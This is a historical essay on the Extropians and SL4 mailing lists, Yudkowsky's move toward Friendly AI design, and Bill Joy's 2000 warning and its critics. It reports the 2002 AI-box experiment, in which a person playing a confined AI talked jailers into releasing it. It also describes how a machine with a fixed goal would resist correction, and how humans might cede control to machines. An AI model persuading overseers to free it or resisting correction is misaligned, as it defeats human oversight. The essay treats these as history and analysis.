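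The email list began in 1991. More recalled in 1996 that Perry Metzger started it and soon handed it over. Burch (1998), a director of More's Extropy Institute, wrote in *META*, a statement of the list's rules, that for a long time only institute members and other paying subscribers could join, and that most of them knew one another. In about 1995 the list dropped its fee, and strangers began to join. Under rules that a subscriber quoted in October 1996, the list was not a forum for "debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect members to refute the argument and eventually ignore it. This saved the regulars from repeating themselves but discouraged the people most likely to question the group's shared beliefs.

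Yudkowsky started a separate list in April 1999 for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to help bring about the Singularity. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians at their best as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but also reported complaints that they spent too little time on what to do now. His SL4 list followed, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber remembers artificial general intelligence as the list's main subject. SL4 had a moderator, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

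SL4 also led to an experiment. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of any confinement, and in 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that even a human could do it. He played the machine in a text conversation, and a volunteer who was sure they could refuse to release it played the jailer. The first two volunteers let him out. He did not publish what he had said to them, and two trials are weak evidence, but the result does count against the assumption that a jailer can always refuse.

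### A common outlook

More's principles made the acronym BEST DO IT SO: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. The last was the libertarian belief that markets and voluntary cooperation organise society better than governments do. The FAQ's ten recommended books included Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children*, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that human ingenuity keeps resources from running out. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for *The Observer*, called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

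Three members, Finney, Nick Szabo and the computer engineer Wei Dai, worked on digital money. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) names them as the three likely candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of bitcoin. People who saw governments as the problem and inventions as the solution were unlikely to ask for a ban on a dangerous technology, and more likely to want to develop it first.

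The FAQ put the Singularity at about 2035, based mainly on a comparison of computer hardware with the brain. It assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. In 1998 a company could buy about 100 personal computers for the cost of hiring one engineer, and together they could process about 2 × 10¹² bits per second. That was 50,000 times slower than the brain, a gap of about sixteen doublings, which would take 32 years at two years each. The calculation estimates when the hardware will be available but assumes that somebody will know how to program it.

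People who agreed on the date of the Singularity could still expect different events. The FAQ defined it as the time when progress is fastest, the middle of an S-curve, after which physical limits slow progress down. That period could be entirely comprehensible, whereas Vinge meant the point beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future.

Some members distrusted such forecasts altogether. In December 1996, a message headed *PREDICTION* collected older forecasts that had extended trends far beyond the data. One predicted that vehicles would reach nearly infinite speed by 1982. Another, from 1961, predicted that everyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

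### Two weeks on Vinge's Singularity

Hanson thought discussions of the Singularity made no progress because everyone had a different version in mind. In September 1998 he tried to get the list's members to examine a single version closely. He chose Vinge's because people associated the word most with Vinge. *Extropy Online* published a set of invited comments, list members argued from 6 to 19 September, and Hanson later selected fifteen of their messages for his website.

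Vinge had written that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speed-up would look almost vertical beside human history. Hanson took this to mean that progress gets faster as processors do. He thought history contradicted this idea, because progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains stayed the same, and processors had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without raising economic growth much.

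Finney answered that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to matter. If their power kept growing, he argued, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades, and the ability to solve problems might then grow a thousandfold and eventually a billionfold. Hanson replied that even if this were right, output might double only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. But an economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, so Hanson, though a sceptic, was accepting, at least for the sake of argument, a larger change than the Industrial Revolution.

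They also disagreed about whether society could keep up. Finney imagined a "social shear", with some people taking up new ideas quickly, others hanging back and others trying to hold everything together. Hanson said that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that how quickly they absorbed change had long limited growth. If that continues, their own slowness partly protects institutions from technology, since an invention nobody has adopted cannot overwhelm them. Weapons are an exception, because they can affect everyone even if only one government adopts them.

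Hanson called Yudkowsky's web essay "Staring into the Singularity" the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He asked why, if the world's total brainpower sets the rate at which computers improve, the doubling time had not changed in step with the human population, which had tripled since 1930. If the rate depends only on the people doing computer research, then doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he didn't think anybody expected. He asked whether anyone had figures. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom's group found that keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

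Yudkowsky withdrew his claim of endless doublings but still argued for positive feedback. Once technology improves intelligence, he argued, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already occurred. Damien Sullivan, another member, pointed out that engineers were already in such a loop, because they needed existing chips to design new ones. He accepted that the loop would continue but saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

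Finney's most original message challenged a popular comparison, that people will understand posthumans, the enhanced beings of the future, no better than insects understand people. He objected that insects don't understand anything, so the fair question is whether their simple picture of the world works when humans are in it. Often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from collectors, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise predict a few things that matter to them about posthumans without understanding any posthuman's thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from competition and natural selection might produce such predictions.

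The reply is a good one to anybody who says that nothing can be known, but it is not very comforting. Butterflies can avoid humans because large animals chased them for millions of years before humans appeared, and people would have no such practice with posthumans. The insects we see today are also only the species that survived living alongside us.

Vinge joined in on 16 September, through Hanson, and reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. He also ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff" (a sudden one) among large numbers of small connected computers. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people might never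 learn to manage complicated software. Five years earlier, he had written that if the Singularity can happen, it will.

Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle," conceding that his attempt at a focused discussion had failed, but not that his objections had. As far as he could see, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast those changes would come, but Hanson complained that he was unwilling to defend them. Hanson had also wrongly told the list that Vinge disavowed Bostrom's scenario, in which people copy human minds into computers and run them faster. Vinge said that he had not ruled it out, though faster copies would be superhuman only in a weak sense.

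Vinge also made a concession about the word "singularity". Mike Lorrey argued that the Singularity is a horizon, which recedes because people become more intelligent as they approach it. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to somebody who became more than human. He still preferred "singularity", because the change might be as large as the difference between a goldfish and a person, and it was unclear whether anyone could go through that and remain the same individual. Sullivan thought that companies were already superhuman, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747.

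Lorrey had also suggested that some people must already find the builders of the internet superhumanly incomprehensible. In his only contribution to Hanson's selection, the novelist Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the Singularity called *The Spike*, joked that this must be why people used such worshipful words as "geek" and "nerd".

Yudkowsky wrote the best summary, a parody of the King James Bible. In it, each man sees the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, the mathematician, sees something unknowable, Drexler sees control over matter, Hanson sees another economic revolution, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence. The parody ends with everyone still debating. The participants had not settled whether self-improving machines would speed up research faster than research gets harder, and no one in the selected messages proposed a way to find out.

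### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky sounds impatient in his early messages. In *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* and argued that enhanced intelligence would be far more powerful. He explained that he was writing himself because the idea of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the Extropians. By September 1998 he was telling them that humanity already had the resources for a Singularity. In June 1999 he wrote that copying a human mind into a computer was ten times as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. He was comparing only the difficulty, although a copied mind would at least start with human wishes, while a new one would have whatever wishes its programmers gave it.

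Part of the hurry came from fear of nanotechnology. A message to the list in October 1998 included a prediction that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2025 unless gray goo destroyed the world first or "some paranoid" caused a catastrophe. For anybody who saw the choice this way, delay was dangerous and a superintelligence offered rescue. In essays published in 2008, Yudkowsky explained that he had also expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was morally right and then do it. On that assumption, designing its goals would have been a waste of time, or even an interference.

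He founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build such a machine. According to the 2008 essays, he began to consider how to give it a morality around the same year, in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. The institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001.

*Creating Friendly AI* argues that people misjudge machines by treating them as odd humans. Evolution made humans resent orders and want power, so storytellers expect robots to rebel. A machine would have neither these motives nor kindness unless its design led to them. Yudkowsky's example is a machine asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It converts the solar system into computing equipment to work on the problem, killing everyone without bearing them any ill will.

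He proposed that the machine treat its goals as its best estimate so far of something its programmers are trying to describe, rather than having the correct goal permanently written in. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist any change to it, because changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. If the goal is an estimate, a correction improves it. The machine should also study how it came to have its goals, so that it can recognise programmers' mistakes in specifying them. All this has to work before the machine can redesign itself, because afterwards nobody may be able to correct it.

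Good and Wiener had already said that a machine must have the right aims. Yudkowsky added a proposal for how a machine that rewrites itself could go on accepting corrections. The proposal has an obvious weak point, because the programmers must first get the machine to care about their intentions, and a mistake there would distort everything they told it later. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the design but does not demonstrate it with a working program.

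The change of mind was therefore gradual. In mid-1999 he was still comparing routes by difficulty, in 2000 he began working on goals as a precaution, and by 2001 he was arguing that they had to come first. Even then he opposed giving up the research and wanted people to support the projects that took safety seriously. In the 2008 essays he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a rearguard action against the truth, admitting new possibilities one at a time without saying that he had been wrong. He places the full change later, which fits his dismissal of all his work dated 2002 or earlier as obsolete. He wrote those essays years afterwards to teach a lesson from his own errors, so the messages from the time are better evidence for the dates.

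### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 seven futurists, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. Tabarrok, who compared the estimates with events in 2023, mentions estimates for indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says that Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death, minds running on computers and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, but none of this has happened.

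The essay's author replied that if it all happened in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would mostly be a win for him. The commenter offered to eat a hat if more than one of the four came true by then. A factor of two is a generous allowance, because the same defence could be made again in 2056 if the predictions had still not come true. Another reader pointed out that in 1986 Drexler had correctly predicted that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within about a decade, when hardly anybody else imagined one.

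The Extropians' predictions were generally better about software than about physical technology. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco credits them with anticipating cryptocurrency and smart contracts, which are agreements that computers carry out automatically. But some members were building these things, which nobody could do with an asteroid eater, so their success owes something to effort as well as foresight.

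### What the archive can prove

The archive can show that somebody had stated an idea by a certain date, but it is much less useful for showing who stated it first, because the earliest years are missing. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that subscribers to the original list needed an author's permission to forward a message. Publishing the old messages would mean asking a great many people, so he considered their contents "essentially lost".

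Accounts differ on when the list's messages stopped being private. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that messages from before 1998 were private by agreement. Wei Dai then copied the public archive, found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it and asked why. Freeman had suspected that the list was public before it became private, but More replied in August 1996 that it had been private from the start and no longer was. More's account is the most likely, because he helped to make the policy and a working web archive existed by July 1996. If he is right, the gap runs from 1991 to about mid-1996 and covers Vinge's 1993 essay and any early responses from subscribers.

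Dates in the archive also need checking. One folder of *Extropians* messages, from August 2000, has dates running from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some senders had their computer clocks set wrong. Readers can usually work out the order from which messages quote others.

The old messages have become easier to search. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes how a programmer working with the AI model Claude put about 130,000 of them, by some 2,000 authors, into a browsable website. The programmer later added the successor list, bringing the total to about 256,000. The successor's archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops, which leaves a second gap. The site groups messages by topic and keyword, so readers may still miss an idea expressed in unusual words.

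In September 1998 Mitchell Porter joked on the mailing list that he had settled all questions about the Singularity by flipping a coin, and that "Nick Bostrom's 'singleton thesis' is correct". A singleton is a single power that makes the decisions for the whole world. Bostrom published a paper on the idea in 2006, but the joke works only if readers already knew the thesis, so it was circulating at least eight years earlier. The joke does not show that Bostrom got the idea from the list, and a person's subscription does not show that they read a particular message.

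Even the people involved cannot always say who first thought of an idea. Bostrom had published the example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips by 2003. When former list members discussed its origin in 2026, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg each said he might have thought of it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

### The same people in 2026

That conversation took place online on 9 January 2026 between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, four of the list's best-known members. The successor list was still active in April, when Clark (2026) reported the latest revised dates for the Singularity there in *Human extinction outlook*. Mindplex's reporter belongs to the movement and openly rejects Yudkowsky's conclusions.

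Yudkowsky now believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. He considers the Friendly AI project a failure because researchers cannot inspect the workings of today's language models and so do not know the models' real goals. He proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refuse to comply. He would consider the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. This policy is very different from "Spontaneous Order", one of More's principles.

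The others put more faith in several imperfect safeguards that might each catch what the rest miss. They also discussed a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software, which resembles the active shields that Drexler proposed in 1986. Yudkowsky objects that if partial safeguards failed against a superintelligence, people would not survive to improve them. Layered safeguards help more against independent accidents than against an intelligent opponent that can look for a way through all of them, so the disagreement depends largely on whether a superintelligence would be such an opponent.

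Max More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help prevent that. He has become less confident that advanced AI will come soon, and told Prisco he doubts language models will lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky once made a similar argument in "Staring into the Singularity", which gave 150,000 deaths a day as a reason for haste. He now argues for waiting, though people would still die in the meantime, and his case depends on his belief that a superintelligent machine would kill the people it was supposed to save.

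## What did Bill Joy's essay take from others, and what did it add?

The Extropians' arguments about superhuman machines mostly stayed among people who already cared about the subject. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, brought similar fears to a much larger audience through the April issue of *Wired*, a magazine that had championed new technology for years. Bill Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as someone who disliked computers. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might drive humanity extinct, and he wanted researchers to give up some of the work.

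Joy took most of his material from other people and said so, quoting several of them at length. Some people who knew the subject had told him that his arguments were "old hat". He replied by asking whether they had ever reached anybody.

### A conversation in a bar

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle after a technology conference. Ray Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument with Searle that Joy had missed earlier in the day. Kurzweil said that progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious.

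Joy had heard such predictions before and considered them science fiction. He took them seriously this time because they came from Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind. Searle's objection did not reassure him, nor should it have, because a machine would not need to be conscious to replace people.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described humans gaining near immortality by merging with their technology. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He distrusted Kurzweil's judgement about the outcome but hardly questioned his predictions of what engineers would be able to build, or when.

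### One passage, three conclusions

A long quotation in the book troubled Joy most. The quoted writer supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and then considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make decisions because the machines' decisions work better, until society becomes too complicated for anyone to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Nobody deliberately hands over power, and the machines don't seize it. In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines but no longer needs anybody else's labour. It might exterminate everyone else, or persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kinder elite might look after the rest, give them all a wholesome hobby and treat the dissatisfied as patients.

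Readers of Kurzweil's book had to turn the page to discover that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. One badly hurt Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski sent his 35,000-word manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. The FBI recommended printing it in the hope that somebody would recognise the author, and his family did.

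In the manifesto, the passage supports Kaczynski's argument that people will lose their freedom even if technology works perfectly. He was just as gloomy about a future in which computer scientists fail to develop intelligent machines, so his case did not depend on such machines. He wanted a revolution against industrial technology as a whole.

The hobbies in the passage reflect a psychological theory that Joy's readers would not have known. Fleming (2024) explains in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* that Kaczynski believed people need goals that take effort to reach, and called the pursuit of them "the power process". Finding food and shelter used to provide such goals. Modern people make do with "surrogate activities" such as sport, research and activism, which he thought were not enough. Even the kindest future in the passage is therefore bad in his view, because its inhabitants are comfortable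 but have nothing to do that matters.

Fleming, a political theorist, worked from archives that hold copies of much of what the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin, including his journals and drafts. Fleming found that almost none of Kaczynski's ideas came from environmentalists. The main exception was "wild nature", which he adapted from the environmental historian Roderick Nash. Kaczynski objected to technology chiefly because of what he thought it did to people. Commentators in the 1990s had called him an environmentalist, and one compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore.

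In earlier research reported by the magazine UnHerd, Fleming traced the manifesto mainly to three other writers. The zoologist Desmond Morris had compared city dwellers to zoo animals, and the psychologist Martin Seligman had studied how animals and people give up when nothing they do makes a difference. The third was the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. The New Atlantis summarises it as arguing that human control of the social machine is an illusion.

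Kaczynski's account of people drifting into dependence is close to Ellul's view, so Joy's readers were probably meeting a French argument of the 1950s at third hand. The passage also resembles a text from 1863 in which Samuel Butler described humans reduced to "domestic animals", as they are at the end of Kaczynski's account, and one from 1970 in which I. J. Good described how people might stop wanting to switch a machine off. Neither Butler nor Good is among the three sources that Fleming identified, and resemblance alone does not show that Kaczynski had read them.

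Kurzweil, by contrast, printed the passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" as the strongest statement of a view he meant to reject. He agreed that industry had done great damage, but thought there were too many people, and too little nature left, for humanity to go back.

Joy used a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, to show that the danger was real. He would hand friends Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quotes the passage, and watch their reactions when they learned who wrote it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but said that calling him a Luddite did not answer his argument. He was right about that, but readers' shock at learning the author's name is not evidence for the argument.

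Joy quoted a passage from Kaczynski but dropped his call for revolution and most of his concern with freedom. The passage fits rather badly in an essay about extinction. In its first case, nothing copies itself and nobody has to die. People get what they want each time they accept a machine's decision, and they lose control through a long series of choices that were all reasonable when they made them. Joy described this as a matter of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria that result from overusing antibiotics, but more caution about accidents would not help these people.

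### Marsupials, assemblers and the bomb

At about the same time, Joy read *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gave a different account of how machines might displace people. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all of South America's marsupials, because their bodies and brains worked slightly better. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive prices up until humans could not afford to live. He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and support people in style, perhaps for a long while.

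Joy quoted the part about taxes too, but called the whole passage a "textbook dystopia". Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as carrying human culture forward, had not meant it as one. The comparison with marsupials is the weakest part of Moravec's argument. Marsupials could not pass laws, and one of them, the opossum, spread north and now lives as far away as Canada. People's fate in his scenario depends on whether they still control the government that collects the taxes, which the history of mammals can't help us predict.

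Joy had known Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* since the mid-1980s. It had made him feel calm then, because if nanotechnology was going to solve so many problems, he did not need to stay up all night working on them. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and Joy went back to the book. He was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on the dangers. He copied out the warning about gray goo and judged Drexler's safeguards naive.

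Drexler's argument was the same both times Joy read it, and only Joy's opinion of its feasibility had changed. Hasslacher's news was weak evidence for that change, because a molecular circuit can process information but cannot pick up atoms and build things.

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Leslie's estimate was for the next five centuries, which comes to about 7 per cent a century if the risk is constant. Joy left out the period, which made the figure sound much more urgent. He also quoted Kurzweil's remark that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Both estimates were only personal judgements.

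Joy also quoted Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science and soon become able to destroy themselves. Some survive by setting limits on what they may do, while others perish. Joy adopted this parable's moral about limits. He rejected the book's other remedy, settling other worlds, arguing that most people would be left on earth and that the emigrants would probably take their problems with them.

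Joy's main example of people failing to set limits was the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer's team began work because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first. After Germany surrendered, some physicists thought they should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for going on. Joy suspected that the real reason the work continued was momentum. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that nobody had "the courage or the foresight to say no".

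Joy wrote that a revised calculation had reduced the chance of an atomic explosion setting fire to the atmosphere to three in a million, but that figure was reportedly the highest risk Arthur Compton would accept.

The comparison with the bomb has a larger problem, which Joy partly recognised. A few officials and scientists could have stopped the Manhattan Project, but thousands of companies and universities were working on the technologies that worried him, and no small group could make them all stop.

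### What was new

Joy thought that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines might all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. Drexler had said this about molecular machines. Joy's own contribution began when he extended it to robots and engineered organisms, which let him treat three separate worries as one.

Self-replication matters more in some cases than in others. An engineered germ is dangerous because it spreads, whereas an intelligent robot, in Moravec's account or Kaczynski's, is dangerous because of what it can do, and even a few in the right positions might be a threat. Preventing every robot from reproducing would therefore not solve the problem that Joy found in Kurzweil's book.

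Joy was more original about who might cause a disaster. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that one person could do what had once taken a government. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also used Kaczynski as an example of the threat. Recalling *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a disease, Joy remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a biologist.

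Joy exaggerated when he said that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass harm. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It then killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Working with germs takes practical skill that is hard to get from a book. Joy's claim is more convincing as a description of the direction of change, since equipment gets cheaper and methods get easier. A country also cannot deter someone who does not care about being caught.

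Joy's remedy was relinquishment, or giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. He wanted to limit the "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as well as products. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The Americans had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, and that their country would be safer if nobody showed how to make them. International treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy thought inspectors could check companies in a similar way, although on a far larger scale and with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

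### Keeping the optimists' dates

Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler had made their forecasts as enthusiasts, and Joy turned them into warnings without changing the dates much. Until 1999, he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits in about 2010. He then came to believe that molecular electronics could keep it going for another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He thought this would be enough power to match a human being, and that an intelligent robot might therefore be possible by then.

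Joy had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, had not managed it, and thought that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He took this as a reason to expect intelligent machines to go wrong. He could also have taken it as a reason to expect them to arrive late, because fast hardware is useless until somebody writes the program. Still, software can be powerful and unreliable at the same time, which is what he feared.

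In 2026 the hardware forecast looks roughly right. A desktop computer of 2000 did about a billion calculations a second. The fastest graphics cards of 2025 do about a hundred trillion, which is close to what doubling every eighteen months would give. Data-centre chips have passed a million times the speed of a desktop of 2000, if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. Manufacturers achieved this by continuing to shrink silicon transistors and putting thousands of simple processors side by side, with little help from molecular electronics.

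Joy's prediction about robots is harder to judge, and it still has four years to come true. Programs can now hold a conversation, write software and solve difficult problems in mathematics. But no robot can make another without factories full of other machines and people, and the assemblers that Joy thought quite likely within twenty years do not exist. The programs are easier to copy, since anybody with the files and enough hardware can start another one in minutes. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew how fast software could spread, but he considered this a nuisance that could at worst disable a network, and he feared physical replicators instead.

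### "Six billion humans"

Max More, the Extropians' founder, replied on 7 May in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had not read the people who had worked on these problems for years. But More had not read Joy's essay very carefully. He wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec, but Kurzweil was talking to Searle. He also wrote that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of people merging with machines, but Joy did discuss it.

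More's practical objection was stronger. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them health, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only responsible people stopped, the irresponsible would gain the advantage, so he thought open societies should speed up and work on defences.

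More also thought relinquishment was wrong. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". But when people die one by one, others are left to carry on, which isn't true of extinction. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they risk an infinite loss if they don't. Pascal's argument works however small the probability is, but Joy had claimed that the probability of extinction was large. To answer him, More needed to show that it was small or that relinquishment would not reduce it. He argued that relinquishment would not reduce it. He added that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it did improve the odds of survival, because the search for knowledge matters more than mere survival, but extinction would end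 that search too.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with much more of the essay. He shared Joy's view of what was feasible, often defended it against sceptics, and pointed out that he had helped to alarm Joy. But he disagreed about how much to give up. Nanotechnology, he argued, was the result of engineers in many fields making things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as if it were a single project. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and might give terrorists a monopoly on it.

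To support this, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski but introduced him only as "one observer", repeating a trick from his book. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a unified system, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science. John von Neumann had made the same point in 1955, and it is a serious problem for Joy, who needed the parts to be separable. Kaczynski concluded that people should get rid of the whole system, and Kurzweil that they should keep it and manage the risks. The premise does not quite support either conclusion. A society cannot remove chemistry and keep medicine, but it can keep all of chemistry and still decline to make nerve gas.

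Kurzweil allowed for this by proposing "fine-grained" relinquishment. His examples were the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild and Ralph Merkle's design for broadcasting the machines' instructions from outside. But Kurzweil admitted that Merkle's design, the best safeguard he offered, was impossible in biology. It therefore did not apply to engineered germs, which he expected to become dangerous before nanotechnology did.

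He took some comfort from computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but defences improved, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers. He argued that the response would be far more intense if a replicator could kill people. It probably would, but programmers learned to stop viruses by studying ones that had already spread, and Joy worried about replicators that might not leave time for that.

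### What the tunnel left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left out society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused him of "tunnel vision". They had already used this image in *The Social Life of Information*, which described the information age as a ride with a driver who sees only the road straight ahead, while the passengers worry about the cyclists.

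*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) uses nuclear power as its main example of social resistance to a technology. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat every house and drive every car. As late as 1974, the paper reports, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had slowed the technology down. Genetically modified crops were meeting similar resistance. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a type of modified corn and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination it caused.

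These examples show that forecasters who look only at the technology tend to be wrong. The examples are weaker as a reply to Joy, because people could see nuclear plants and refuse to buy the corn, but they can't boycott a germ that one person makes in secret. Opposition to nuclear power also grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a society can learn that way only from accidents it survives.

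Brown and Duguid also observed that every replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they improved sanitation. A virus that is too deadly runs out of hosts. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that a replicator could easily destroy everything. It is less reassuring about mirror bacteria, which might wipe out one host species and survive in others.

Brown and Duguid were most confident about robots, and this part of their argument has aged worst. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. They thought artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could, for example, enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or join a union. Computer programs now debate well. Brown and Duguid had criticised forecasters for counting "1,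 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the later steps were easy, but in this case the steps they thought large took less than 25 years.

In their first reply, Brown and Duguid called Joy's warning a possible "self-unfulfilling prophecy". They wrote that Thomas Malthus had helped to prevent population from outgrowing the food supply by warning that it would. Their second reply undermines this example. By Malthus's arithmetic, population would have grown 256-fold by 2000 and food only ninefold. Population grew sixfold and food kept up. They attributed this to more productive farming and smaller families in cities, and credited Malthus's warning mainly with encouraging the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Malthus is therefore better evidence for another of their points, that an exaggerated threat can lead people to accept cruel or repressive measures.

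### How much could anyone give up?

Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop, and the strength of the objections to relinquishment depends on what he would have included. If he meant all of nanotechnology or robotics, the objections are decisive, because too many people benefit from those fields and nobody could enforce the ban without monitoring almost every laboratory and software company.

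Joy's favourite precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union did not do the same. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay. Max More could fairly have cited this as a case of one side stopping while the other went ahead. But the United States did not obviously lose by stopping, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are hard to use without endangering one's own side.

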